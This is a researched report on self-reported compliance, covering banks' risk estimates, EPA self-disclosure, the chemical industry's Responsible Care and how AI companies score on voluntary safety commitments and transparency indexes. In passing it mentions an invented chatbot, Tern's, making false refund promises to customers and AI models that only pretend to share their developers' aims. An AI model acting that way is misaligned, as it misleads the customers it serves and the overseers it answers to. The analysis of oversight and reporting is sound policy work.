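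Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates were too low only where a low estimate saved the bank capital. If the bankers had forecast badly, or the financial crisis had surprised them, the estimates should have been too low for both groups of loans. Between 2008 and 2012 the banks predicted that 1.76% of the model-based loans would default within a year, and 2.59% did. For the waiting loans they predicted 2.62%, and 2.17% defaulted. Their 2016 working paper put the shortfall on model-based loans at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. In 2008 alone, the estimates for 51,332 model-based loans implied about 785 defaults, and about 1,566 occurred.

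The two groups of loans might still have gone to different kinds of company. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, where only one bank had already moved its loan to the new system. Both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default in the coming year. The estimates that counted towards capital were 22 to 29% lower than those that did not.

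### One loan portfolio in numbers

Suppose a bank has lent €2 million, unsecured, to each of 500 very safe companies, €1 billion in all. It estimates that each has a 0.06% chance of defaulting in a year, so it expects about one default every three years. In the German data, the safest quarter of the model-based loans had an average estimate of 0.06%, but 0.53% of them defaulted. At that rate the bank would see two or three defaults every year.

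The bank needs €19 million of capital on its own estimate of the default rate, but would need €61 million on the actual rate. Regulators' standard assumption is that a bank loses 45% of a bad loan. The two or three defaults in an ordinary year would therefore cost it roughly €2.4 million, and nobody would notice the shortfall in capital. But if 50 of the companies failed in a severe recession, the bank would lose €45 million. It would survive that with €61 million of capital but not with €19 million, which is less than half the loss.

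The table gives the figures for all the model-based loans, sorted into four equal groups by the bank's own estimate.

| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 on the bank's estimate | Capital per €100 on actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.1% | Nearly 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
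| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By this rough calculation, accurate estimates would have raised the capital the banks had to hold for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

Because of the formula's shape, banks gain the most by lowering estimates that are already low, and the largest errors are in the top row of the table, where estimates are lowest. Some of that pattern would appear even if every estimate were honest, because random errors make some estimates too low, and sorting by estimate puts many of those loans in the top row. But random errors should also make the estimates in the bottom row too high, and they were still slightly too low. Behn and colleagues reduced this problem by also sorting companies by their average estimate across banks. For the safer half of companies, the estimates that counted toward capital requirements were about 30% below those that did not, compared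 with about 12% for the riskier half.

### Did the banks know?

Other comparisons link the errors to what a bank stood to gain. Among model-based loans to the same company in the same year, banks with lower capital ratios reported lower risk. Each extra percentage point of capital went with a risk estimate about 2% higher. Banks that earned more of their income from lending also reported lower risk than banks with large investment businesses. The incentive model in "Why a company would report a risk, or keep it quiet" predicts this pattern, and honest mistakes would not obviously produce it.

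The chance of detection seems to have mattered too. Banks underreported less for borrowers with a public credit rating from an outside agency, which a supervisor could compare with the bank's estimate. Only 0.1% of the companies had such a rating, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The interest rates are more incriminating. Banks charged an average of 8.8% on the model-based loans and 7.9% on those still waiting to move to the models, and the gap remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company. The people who priced the loans seem to have known about risks that the banks left out of their reports to supervisors. Supervisors could not see the interest rates, and Behn and colleagues could work them out from loan balances and company accounts for only a small part of the sample.

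Even so, they do not accuse the banks of outright fraud. When a portfolio moved to the new system, the estimates for the companies already in it did not fall significantly, perhaps because supervisors would have noticed. The errors were worse for new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than estimates for loans made in the year before. This could happen if, for example, a loan officer hears that a client's managers are quarrelling and leaves it out of the model, which then produces a reassuring estimate.

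Some of the shortfall could arise even if no bank changed its estimates. Suppose three banks honestly put a company's risk of default at 1%, 2% and 3%. The most optimistic bank needs the least capital, offers the cheapest loan and wins the business, so the register contains only the 1% estimate. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they think the interest rates show that banks were aware of the risk.

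The study is therefore good evidence that rewarding a low risk estimate makes estimates lower, and weaker evidence about anyone's intentions. Behn and colleagues cite three other papers that confirm the finding in different settings. Regulators have also acted on the problem. The later Basel III rules set minimum values for the estimates and limit how far a bank's models can reduce its required capital. In 2017 the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. Behn and colleagues doubt that better supervision alone will be enough, because banks adapt to whatever model the rules prescribe.

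The waiting loans may be the most useful part of the study for AI, because the same banks gave slightly pessimistic estimates when nothing depended on the answer. A Japanese company that fills in its checklist for its own managers, with nothing to gain from a good result, may be similarly candid. The German evidence suggests that if a ministry rewarded good checklists, for example by excusing those companies from a later review, the answers would become more favourable without the systems becoming safer. A developer that has promised not to launch a model above a certain danger score already has the banks' incentive to report favourably, because a lower score is worth money to it.

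### Companies that confess to violations

The closest parallel to a voluntary AI report is a company telling a regulator about a violation the regulator has not found, since banks' risk reports are mandatory. The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has rewarded companies for doing this since 1995. One part of an EPA fine takes back what the company gained by breaking the rule, and another part punishes it. Under the agency's Audit Policy, a company avoids the punitive part if it finds the violation through regular audits, reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 and takes steps to prevent another. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way pays a quarter of the punitive part. On a $100,000 fine with a punitive part of $70,000, the first company would pay $30,000 and the second $47,500.

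In the 2011 version of their study, Toffel and Short found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had shifted their attention away from these companies, and the improvement suggests that they were right to do so. The improvement in compliance would be weak evidence by itself, because inspectors find fewer violations when they visit less often, so the environmental results matter more.

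Toffel and Short explain the result by the risk a company takes when it discloses a violation. Almost any company can sign a code of conduct, but a company that reports its own violation gives the regulator something to use against it. Careless companies are less likely to do that, so the regulator learns something about a company from its decision to report. In their 2008 working paper, however, Toffel and Short found that facilities with clean records had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution after they joined, but found no evidence of this improvement at facilities with a history of violations. A self-reported violation may therefore be most informative when it comes from a company the regulator already had reason to trust.

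Neither version shows that the companies reported everything they found. The companies that chose to disclose may also have been improving already, in which case the policy did not cause the improvement. This possibility matters less to a regulator who only wants to know where to send inspectors.

The violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's Audit Policy were mostly minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, examined 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, with about 3,400 violations. Failures to file reports or keep records made up 91.5% of these, compared with 17.0% of the violations in the EPA's ordinary enforcement cases. In one group of 600 violations that the agency publicised, 511 came from the telephone company GTE, which had not notified the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. A missing report can be serious if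 it concerns a large store of poison, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared fines before any discount. These too suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious.

This fits the prediction that companies disclose what is least damaging to them, but it does not prove that they hid worse violations. The EPA's discount excludes violations that caused or might cause serious harm, so a company with a dangerous leak had less reason to use the policy. Regular audits may also find many paperwork errors. The study shows that a count of disclosures is a poor measure of honesty. In May 2000 the EPA announced that about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities by October 1999, but these counts did not measure how much pollution was involved.

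Short and Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently been the target of enforcement, and also if the law protected them from prosecution over what they disclosed. Inspectors probably pick facilities that have more to confess, which could explain part of the link with enforcement. Still, the link is what one would expect if companies report because they think someone may find out anyway.

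An AI company that publishes an embarrassing test result may be signaling its honesty by accepting harm to itself, like a factory that reports a leak. But the EPA could check the factory's past inspections before deciding how much to trust it, and could fine factories that failed to report. The three governments can do neither with AI companies under their voluntary schemes.

### A code that chief executives signed

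The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembles the White House commitments more closely than anything in banking does. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched the programme in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Each company had to assess its own progress on more than 100 management practices every year and submit the result, signed by its chief executive.

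The association set no targets for pollution, required no outside checks, and had never expelled a company for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that using less office paper could satisfy the code's demand for continuing reductions in waste.

King and Lenox studied emissions from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, weighting chemicals by toxicity and comparing each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that joined Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, polluted more for their size and type than those that did not, and they then improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test, which in effect compared companies before and after they joined or left. Few companies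 joined or left in those years, so that test could easily have missed a real effect. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully report progress while doing no better than anyone else.

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, raises two problems with King and Lenox's earlier study. The first is that companies with the hardest pollution problems may have joined to get help. The second is that the study relied partly on plants' own figures for yearly changes in production, and a plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

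To address the objection, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join the programme that were unrelated to the factory they were studying. For example, political pressure over a factory in New Jersey might lead a company to join, and the programme would then also cover its factory in Louisiana. If the Louisiana factory became cleaner or dirtier, the programme would be a more plausible cause than local conditions. This assumes that the company did not transfer cleaner technology from one factory to the other.

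*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and reported worse results for the programme than King and Lenox had. It estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. An earlier version of the study had found no reduction on average, and only some of its tests showed an increase, of 7 to 9%, in pollution relative to plant size. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither team found the improvement that the programme promised.

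Both also depended on the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of emissions that companies must by law report themselves. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the database with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops in emissions did not always show up in the air. A monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and other factories, so a mismatch does not prove that a particular plant lied. *EPA Toxic Release Inventory (Data Quality)*, from the National Institute of Statistical Sciences, describes figures that jump tenfold in one year of an otherwise flat series. King and Lenox acknowledge that if members of Responsible Care reported more carefully than other companies, they would look dirtier than they were.

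Neither team compared the signed self-assessments with what happened at the plants, so the studies cannot show that any chief executive signed a false statement. They do show that an industry can run a detailed self-assessment programme for years without its members becoming cleaner than their competitors. AI schemes are more likely to fail in this way than through outright lying. AI Verify's process checks have the same weakness as the chemical code, since a company can truthfully tick "Yes" without making its system safer.

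### Adding outside checks

In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman answered King and Lenox by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every company in Responsible Care had to obtain certification from an outside body, which let researchers compare the same plants with and without an outside check.

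*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found the same for accidents, using data on 1,136 facilities. Statistically insignificant results don't rule out a modest benefit, especially for events as rare as accidents, but certification clearly did not transform the programme.

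A likely reason is that a certifier can approve a company for having a management system without measuring any pollution. Who chooses and pays the certifier may also matter, and a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this (see "Whether outside auditors make reports more accurate").

The evidence on accidents is more favourable to the original programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They found that membership made a plant safer, although they had also found that it made pollution worse. The results may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours suffer most of the harm from pollution. If so, AI companies may follow their own rules fairly well when a fault would hurt their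 customers or their business, and less well when it would mainly hurt strangers.

Reviews of similar programmes are mostly discouraging. Toffel and Short cite a 2008 meta-analysis in which Darnall and Sides pooled earlier studies and concluded that members of voluntary environmental programmes did not improve more than non-members. Some programmes with monitoring and certification did better. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that inspects nuclear plants and by one account greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice passed its findings to the commission, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the Tuck School of Business' summary of King's later research,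 also names outside pressure and impartial evaluation as features of programmes that work.

### What nobody can look up for an AI system

The German study worked because the banks had made a numerical prediction about each loan, and a year later anyone with the register could see whether the prediction was right. Shops could check some AI faults in the same way, such as the false refund promises Tern's chatbot made.

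The most serious risks have no such record. If five developers each reported a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the true figure for each was 1%, there would still be a 61% chance of ten years without a catastrophe. A clean record would therefore be almost no evidence that the reports were accurate. Even though the German banks had thousands of defaults to count, their supervisors, who examined one model at a time, missed the pattern.

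AI companies also lack a common measure. German banks all estimated how likely a borrower was to default within a year, so if two banks gave different estimates for the same company, at least one was wrong. Two AI developers that call their models safe may mean different things. There are also far fewer AI companies to study. With only a dozen, a study can't separate the effect of a reporting scheme from other differences between the companies, which was already hard with more than 3,000 chemical plants.

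A government could create part of the missing record by asking a model's developer and two laboratories with no stake in its launch to measure how often the model helps with a specified cyberattack. If the developer's figures were consistently lower than the laboratories' across many models, that would resemble the gap between the German estimates that saved a bank money and those that did not. The comparison would still not reveal the true risk, because all three could overlook the same danger.

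## How AI companies score on their public promises

Several groups have graded AI companies on their promises using the documents the companies publish, which are the easiest evidence to get. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the fullest study of the White House commitments, scored all sixteen companies that signed. The scores measure how much evidence each company had published of keeping its promises, not the share of promises it kept. The average company got a little over half marks.

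### Turning eight promises into 480 scores

The commitments are loosely worded, so Wang and colleagues took phrases from the text and turned each into a yes-or-no question, which they call an indicator. Each of the eight commitments produced two to seven indicators. The one on societal risks, for example, became four: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They scored 16 companies on all 30 indicators, giving 480 scores.

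A company earned a point if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes. The researchers accepted nothing from journalists, leaks or outside tests, and nothing published after 31 December 2024. They collected each company's main documents by hand, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for more and checked every link it returned. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI and Phi-4 for Microsoft.

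Two of the researchers scored the companies separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). The whole team then discussed the other 117. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though two people choosing "yes" or "no" at random with equal odds would agree on about half the scores. The two researchers disagreed on about seven of the 30 scores per company, so a gap of one or two points between companies means very little.

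Much of the disagreement came from the White House commitments themselves, which did not define terms such as "protecting children". Meta earned that point because it works with two child-protection organisations. But Wang and colleagues point out that it also encrypts messages end to end, which stops anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children in them. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that undermined the commitment.

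### Who scored well, and on what

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%. Anthropic had 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. IBM was next with 53.3%. Apple came last with 4 points, or 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

The mean was 53.3%. This figure and the company scores above come from the results section of the conference proceedings version. The abstract of that version gives 54%, and the longer version posted online gives 52.3%, but nothing important depends on the difference.

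The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than the eight that signed that September (69.0% against 44.6%). Both groups had at least fifteen months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suit the first group's business better. This is plausible, since the July text used several of those companies' own models as reference points.

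The table gives each commitment's average score from the longer version, with an example of how the researchers awarded or withheld a point.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | IBM had staff volunteers attack its model but did not show that they covered misuse and national security: no point |
| Sharing information | 4 | 50% | Every company had joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium: one point each |
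| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | Meta said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it did: no point |
| Outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% | Microsoft launched a bounty programme for flaws in its AI: point |
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% | Nvidia's flagship model makes no sound or images: all four points |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | Google described outside tests of Gemini but not their results: no point |
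| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Apple publishes research on privacy: point |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | Cohere supported a multilingual AI project, which the researchers did not consider close enough to the challenges named: no point |

All sixteen companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do. Wang and colleagues think they did so for market reasons, since it is hard to sell a model without describing its abilities. They also report that eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so protecting them is among the more serious promises on the list.

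The paper also reports two different averages for weight security. The results section of the proceedings version gives 22.9%, while that version's abstract and the longer version give 17%. The gap seems to come from Palantir, a data-analysis company. A table in the longer version gives Palantir all three weight-security points by default, because the researchers did not think it developed frontier models. The sixteen companies have 11 of 48 possible points (22.9%) with those three and 8 (17%) without them. If Palantir keeps its points, only ten companies score zero. The lower figure fits the evidence better, because Palantir's points are not based on anything it published.

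### Why a zero is not a broken promise

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could keep the other seven, publish nothing about them, and score zero on all seven. A company could also score points for commitments it had not kept, because the researchers had no inside access to check whether its documents were true.

A disclosure score can be higher or lower than the rate at which a company keeps its promises (its compliance rate), and it can rank two companies in the wrong order. Suppose Tern, the invented chatbot company, makes ten promises, keeps eight and publishes good evidence for five. It scores 50%, although its compliance rate is 80%. A competitor that keeps only five of the same promises, but publishes confident, detailed statements about seven, scores 70%.

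Some companies have good reasons to withhold information. A detailed account of how a developer protects its model weights would help anyone planning to steal them, and Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could undermine security. They add that a company may not be free to disclose information it has shared with a government or another company.

They reply that at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI described protections for their weights. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they limit which employees have access, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. If these companies could publish that much safely, others probably could too.

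The reply works well for statements this general, because a thief gains little from learning that OpenAI has an internal tool for controlling access. It works less well for the details an outsider would need to judge whether the tool is any good, which are also the details a company has most reason to keep secret. A government inspector bound to confidentiality could examine them, but the White House scheme did not provide for inspectors.

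Eight of the sixteen companies did not make models that produce sound or images, so the watermarking commitment did not apply to them, but the researchers still gave them all four watermarking points. This is why watermarking has by far the highest average in the table, although the companies that did make such models also scored well, averaging 83.9%.

Inflection, which makes a chatbot called Pi, scored 11 points out of 30, or 36.7%, the same as Adobe. But four of Inflection's points were for indicators that did not apply to it, while Adobe makes an image generator and had earned its watermarking points. Without those four indicators, Inflection has 7 points out of 26, or 26.9%, well behind Adobe. The same correction for all eight companies lowers the average of the sixteen by about four percentage points.

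### The one promise to publish

A company that promised to publish its safety evaluations and did not has broken that promise, whatever it did in private. Disclosure and compliance are therefore nearly the same thing for the public reporting commitment, and its 64% average is the most informative number in the study on whether companies kept their word.

Scores varied widely from one item to another. Every company reported its model's capabilities, and every company except Apple reported unsuitable uses for its model. But the company-by-company tables in the longer version of Wang and colleagues' paper show that at least ten of the sixteen companies earned no point for reporting safety evaluations, and at least nine earned none for reporting the results of adversarial testing. Apple and Meta described how they attacked their models but left out the results.

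This roughly fits the idea that companies disclose favourable facts more readily than unfavourable ones, but the numbers are weaker evidence for it than they appear. At least ten companies earned the point for reporting limitations, which are unfavourable by definition. That point was easy to earn, however. Google got it for a short section at the end of a technical report, and Cohere for listing the languages its model supports. Companies seem more willing to admit weaknesses in general terms than to publish test results showing how serious those weaknesses are.

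Strict marking also explains some of the zeros. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia published safety results for their models but lost the point because none of the results covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is not known whether Nvidia ever ran such a test.

Even here, a score of zero does not quite prove a breach. The companies that signed in July 2023 promised reports only on models beyond the industry frontier, which may exclude a flagship such as Phi-4. For those that signed in September, the White House changed the standard of comparison to the company's own most advanced model.

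### When companies marked their own work

Eight of the sixteen companies had published some account of how they were meeting the commitments, but the researchers did not always accept these accounts. Meta said it had fulfilled the promise to share information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers counted this as public reporting and gave Meta no point for information sharing, which they took to mean sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce cited a bounty programme that rewards people for finding security flaws as evidence that it was meeting its commitments, but had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

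These cases bear more directly on honesty than the scores do, because they compare a company's claim about itself with someone else's judgement. Neither shows that the company said anything false. Meta interpreted a vague promise differently, and Salesforce's programme may well have covered its AI. But the cases do show how easily a company can declare success when nobody has defined it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilment, and suggest that companies publish a report on each promise six months after making it.

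They single out Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the action it says it has taken. Critics can go through the page line by line, though it does not prove that Anthropic took those actions.

Wang and colleagues describe an *MIT Technology Review* article with similar findings. In July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information, encouraging outside reports of flaws, and public reporting. Her findings support the researchers' reading of the documents, but they add little evidence about what happened inside the companies, since both she and the researchers relied mainly on what the companies said about themselves.

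### Is disclosure getting worse?

Wang and colleagues' study covers a single point in time, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, allows some comparison over time. A foundation model is a large, general model on which people can build many products. The index awards up to 100 points for disclosures about how a company built its model, what the model can do, what risks it has and how people use it.

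*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies. The average was just over 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each.

Scores fell sharply in 2025, but the questions had also changed. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, and the 2025 edition was the first to revise them. The new list has more indicators on where training data comes from, how people use the model, and how the company monitors it after release. It also requires details where general descriptions used to be enough. A company that disclosed the same information in 2024 and 2025 could therefore have lost points.

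The index also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI in 2025, and xAI's score pulled the average down. Comparing each company's score with its own earlier one removes the effect of the new companies, but not of the new questions. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

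Harder questions could easily explain a loss of 2 or 5 points. They are less likely to explain the losses at Meta and Mistral, since other companies faced the same questions and lost far less. The clearest evidence of real decline is when a company stopped answering a question it had answered before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing power and energy its training used and how much carbon it emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, although it was still one of the top three companies.

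The earlier improvement, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, needs the same caution. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked the companies to submit reports, and fourteen did. The average report contained new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues attribute much of that year's improvement to the new method.

That result is encouraging. Once companies received a specific list of questions and were told that the answers would count towards a ranking, they published many things they had kept quiet about. Some of the silence in the White House study may have the same explanation, since the government never sent the companies a form and nobody was expecting answers.

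### Reports that companies wrote themselves

According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies wrote their own transparency reports for the 2025 edition: IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The index team wrote reports for the other six: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The team gathered information on those six through its own searches and AI agents, and manually reviewed everything the agents found.

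Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. This may be because open companies are more willing to take part, or because a company knows where its own information is and can add to it, while an outsider has to search and may miss something. In either case, the score partly measures how much effort a company put into the index, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

Taking part did not guarantee a good result. Meta wrote its own report but scored 31. Anthropic did not write one, yet it had disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI had, and more. OpenAI was ahead on only two indicators, its bounty programme for AI flaws and its policy on keeping and deleting data.

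Self-written reports would matter more if the index graded accuracy. Most indicators measure whether a company has disclosed something, such as how much energy it used to train a model. A company that published half the true figure could still earn the point unless someone noticed. The index is therefore good evidence of non-disclosure but reveals little about misreporting.

It does contain evidence about how informative published test results are. Most companies disclosed evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can get a high score without having the ability the test is supposed to measure, so a company could report the score accurately and still mislead its readers.

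### Why the rankings disagree

The two studies rank the same companies very differently. IBM scored 53.3% on the White House commitments, compared with OpenAI's 83.3%, but came first in the Transparency Index. Of the six companies that the index has scored in all three editions, only Meta scored lower than OpenAI in 2025. Differences in authorship are unlikely to explain this, since Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both studies.

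The more likely reason is that the studies asked different questions. The White House list concentrates on red-teaming, security and sharing information about dangers, which the leading laboratories often talk about. The index gives about a third of its points to what went into the model, including training data and computing power. Leading laboratories tend to keep this information secret, and Wan and colleagues found that inputs were among the least transparent areas. The studies also looked at different models about a year apart.

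Part of the explanation may also be that business customers can demand information that ordinary users can't. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses, including IBM, earned about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosures on data, computing and other inputs. But four companies are too few to rule out other explanations, such as that these companies have less to lose by revealing how they train their models.

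A company that wants to look open can choose to mention the ranking that favors it. An overall score is less useful to readers than the answer to a specific question, such as whether the company published the results of its tests for dangerous abilities.

### The promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a further set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, to the British and South Korean governments. Nine of them, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had also signed the White House commitments. Others included Mistral in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and Zhipu in China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, records three outcomes that the companies should achieve, which Wang and colleagues list as better risk management, accountability for safe development,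 and openness towards outsiders.

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This central Seoul promise is much easier to check than most of the White House ones, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. By then, four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists ten of the original signatories, but not IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had the best score in the Transparency Index, although it is not on METR's list of companies that had published a framework.

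Publishing a framework only partly fulfils the promise, since the document may be vague or incomplete. The Midas Project (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns for AI companies to keep their commitments, graded the frameworks in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. It announced in February 2025 that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled the promise in full. This is a strict test, because a company that missed a single part fails it along with one that did nothing.

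The Midas Project also credited many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with specifically addressing serious dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. This suggests that the group was not looking only for faults.

Still, these grades come from an advocacy group and should carry less weight than a count of published frameworks. Fair-minded readers could hardly dispute whether Samsung had published a framework, but they could disagree about whether a framework defines an unacceptable risk clearly enough. The tracker's creator presented the grades as one opinionated view of the policies as written, with some consideration of whether companies followed them where evidence existed.

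The closest thing to a new grading in 2026 is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. The index grades companies' safety practices in general, so its results can't be compared directly with the Seoul tracker's. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in the July edition Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The reviewers failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

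They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause development at certain levels of danger (see "Changes to safety documents that companies do not announce"). Yet Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition. A company can move up such a ranking while promising less if its other practices improve or its competitors do worse.

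## What participants in the Hiroshima and Singapore schemes report

Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its eleven actions range from testing a system before release to protecting personal data. The OECD then wrote a questionnaire about the code, which is something the White House never sent its signatories, and has published the answers since 2025. At an event recorded by Tokyo College (2026), an institute of the University of Tokyo, an official of Japan's communications ministry said the purpose of self-reporting is to let users, markets and policymakers see safety information and to make companies more likely to follow the code.

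Japanese companies publish self-assessments mainly through the Hiroshima scheme, because they normally don't publish their completed checklists from the AI Guidelines for Business.

### How the Hiroshima framework works

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the first reports under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). The study comes from two Washington think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The first version of the questionnaire, launched in February 2025, had 39 questions in seven sections. They covered how an organisation finds risks, how it manages them, what it publishes about its systems, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it does, and how its work benefits society. Nearly all the questions were open-ended. A company could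 write as much or as little as it liked, and could describe a single model or the whole business.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a company to attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the company comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links open, but they don't check whether the answers are true. The OECD may ask for unpublished supporting information, and it may remove a company from its page of participants if the company's answers turn out to be inaccurate or its conduct doesn't match them. But someone outside the OECD would usually have to discover the problem first. By November 2026 the OECD was telling readers of the reports that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication.

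A company therefore breaks a rule if it knowingly gives a false answer, but not if it gives a vague one. The incentives are much the same as in the American scheme, except that here a company has to write something under every heading, even if only "not applicable".

### The first 24 reports

By late November 2025, 24 organisations had reported. Nine were Japanese, seven American, two Canadian and two German, and one each came from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, but the group also included a South Korean preparatory school and three firms with fewer than ten people.

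The appendix by Bogen and colleagues gives the length of each report, from nine pages for a German consultancy to 60 for Microsoft. The Japanese reports averaged 15 pages and the American ones 28. Length is a poor guide to content. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, submitted the second-longest report, at 43 pages compared with Anthropic's ten, but marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

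Bogen and colleagues found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Most organisations did not clearly separate their current practices from their plans. They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave an error rate or a test score. These problems arose partly because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer accurately by mentioning that it has a policy.

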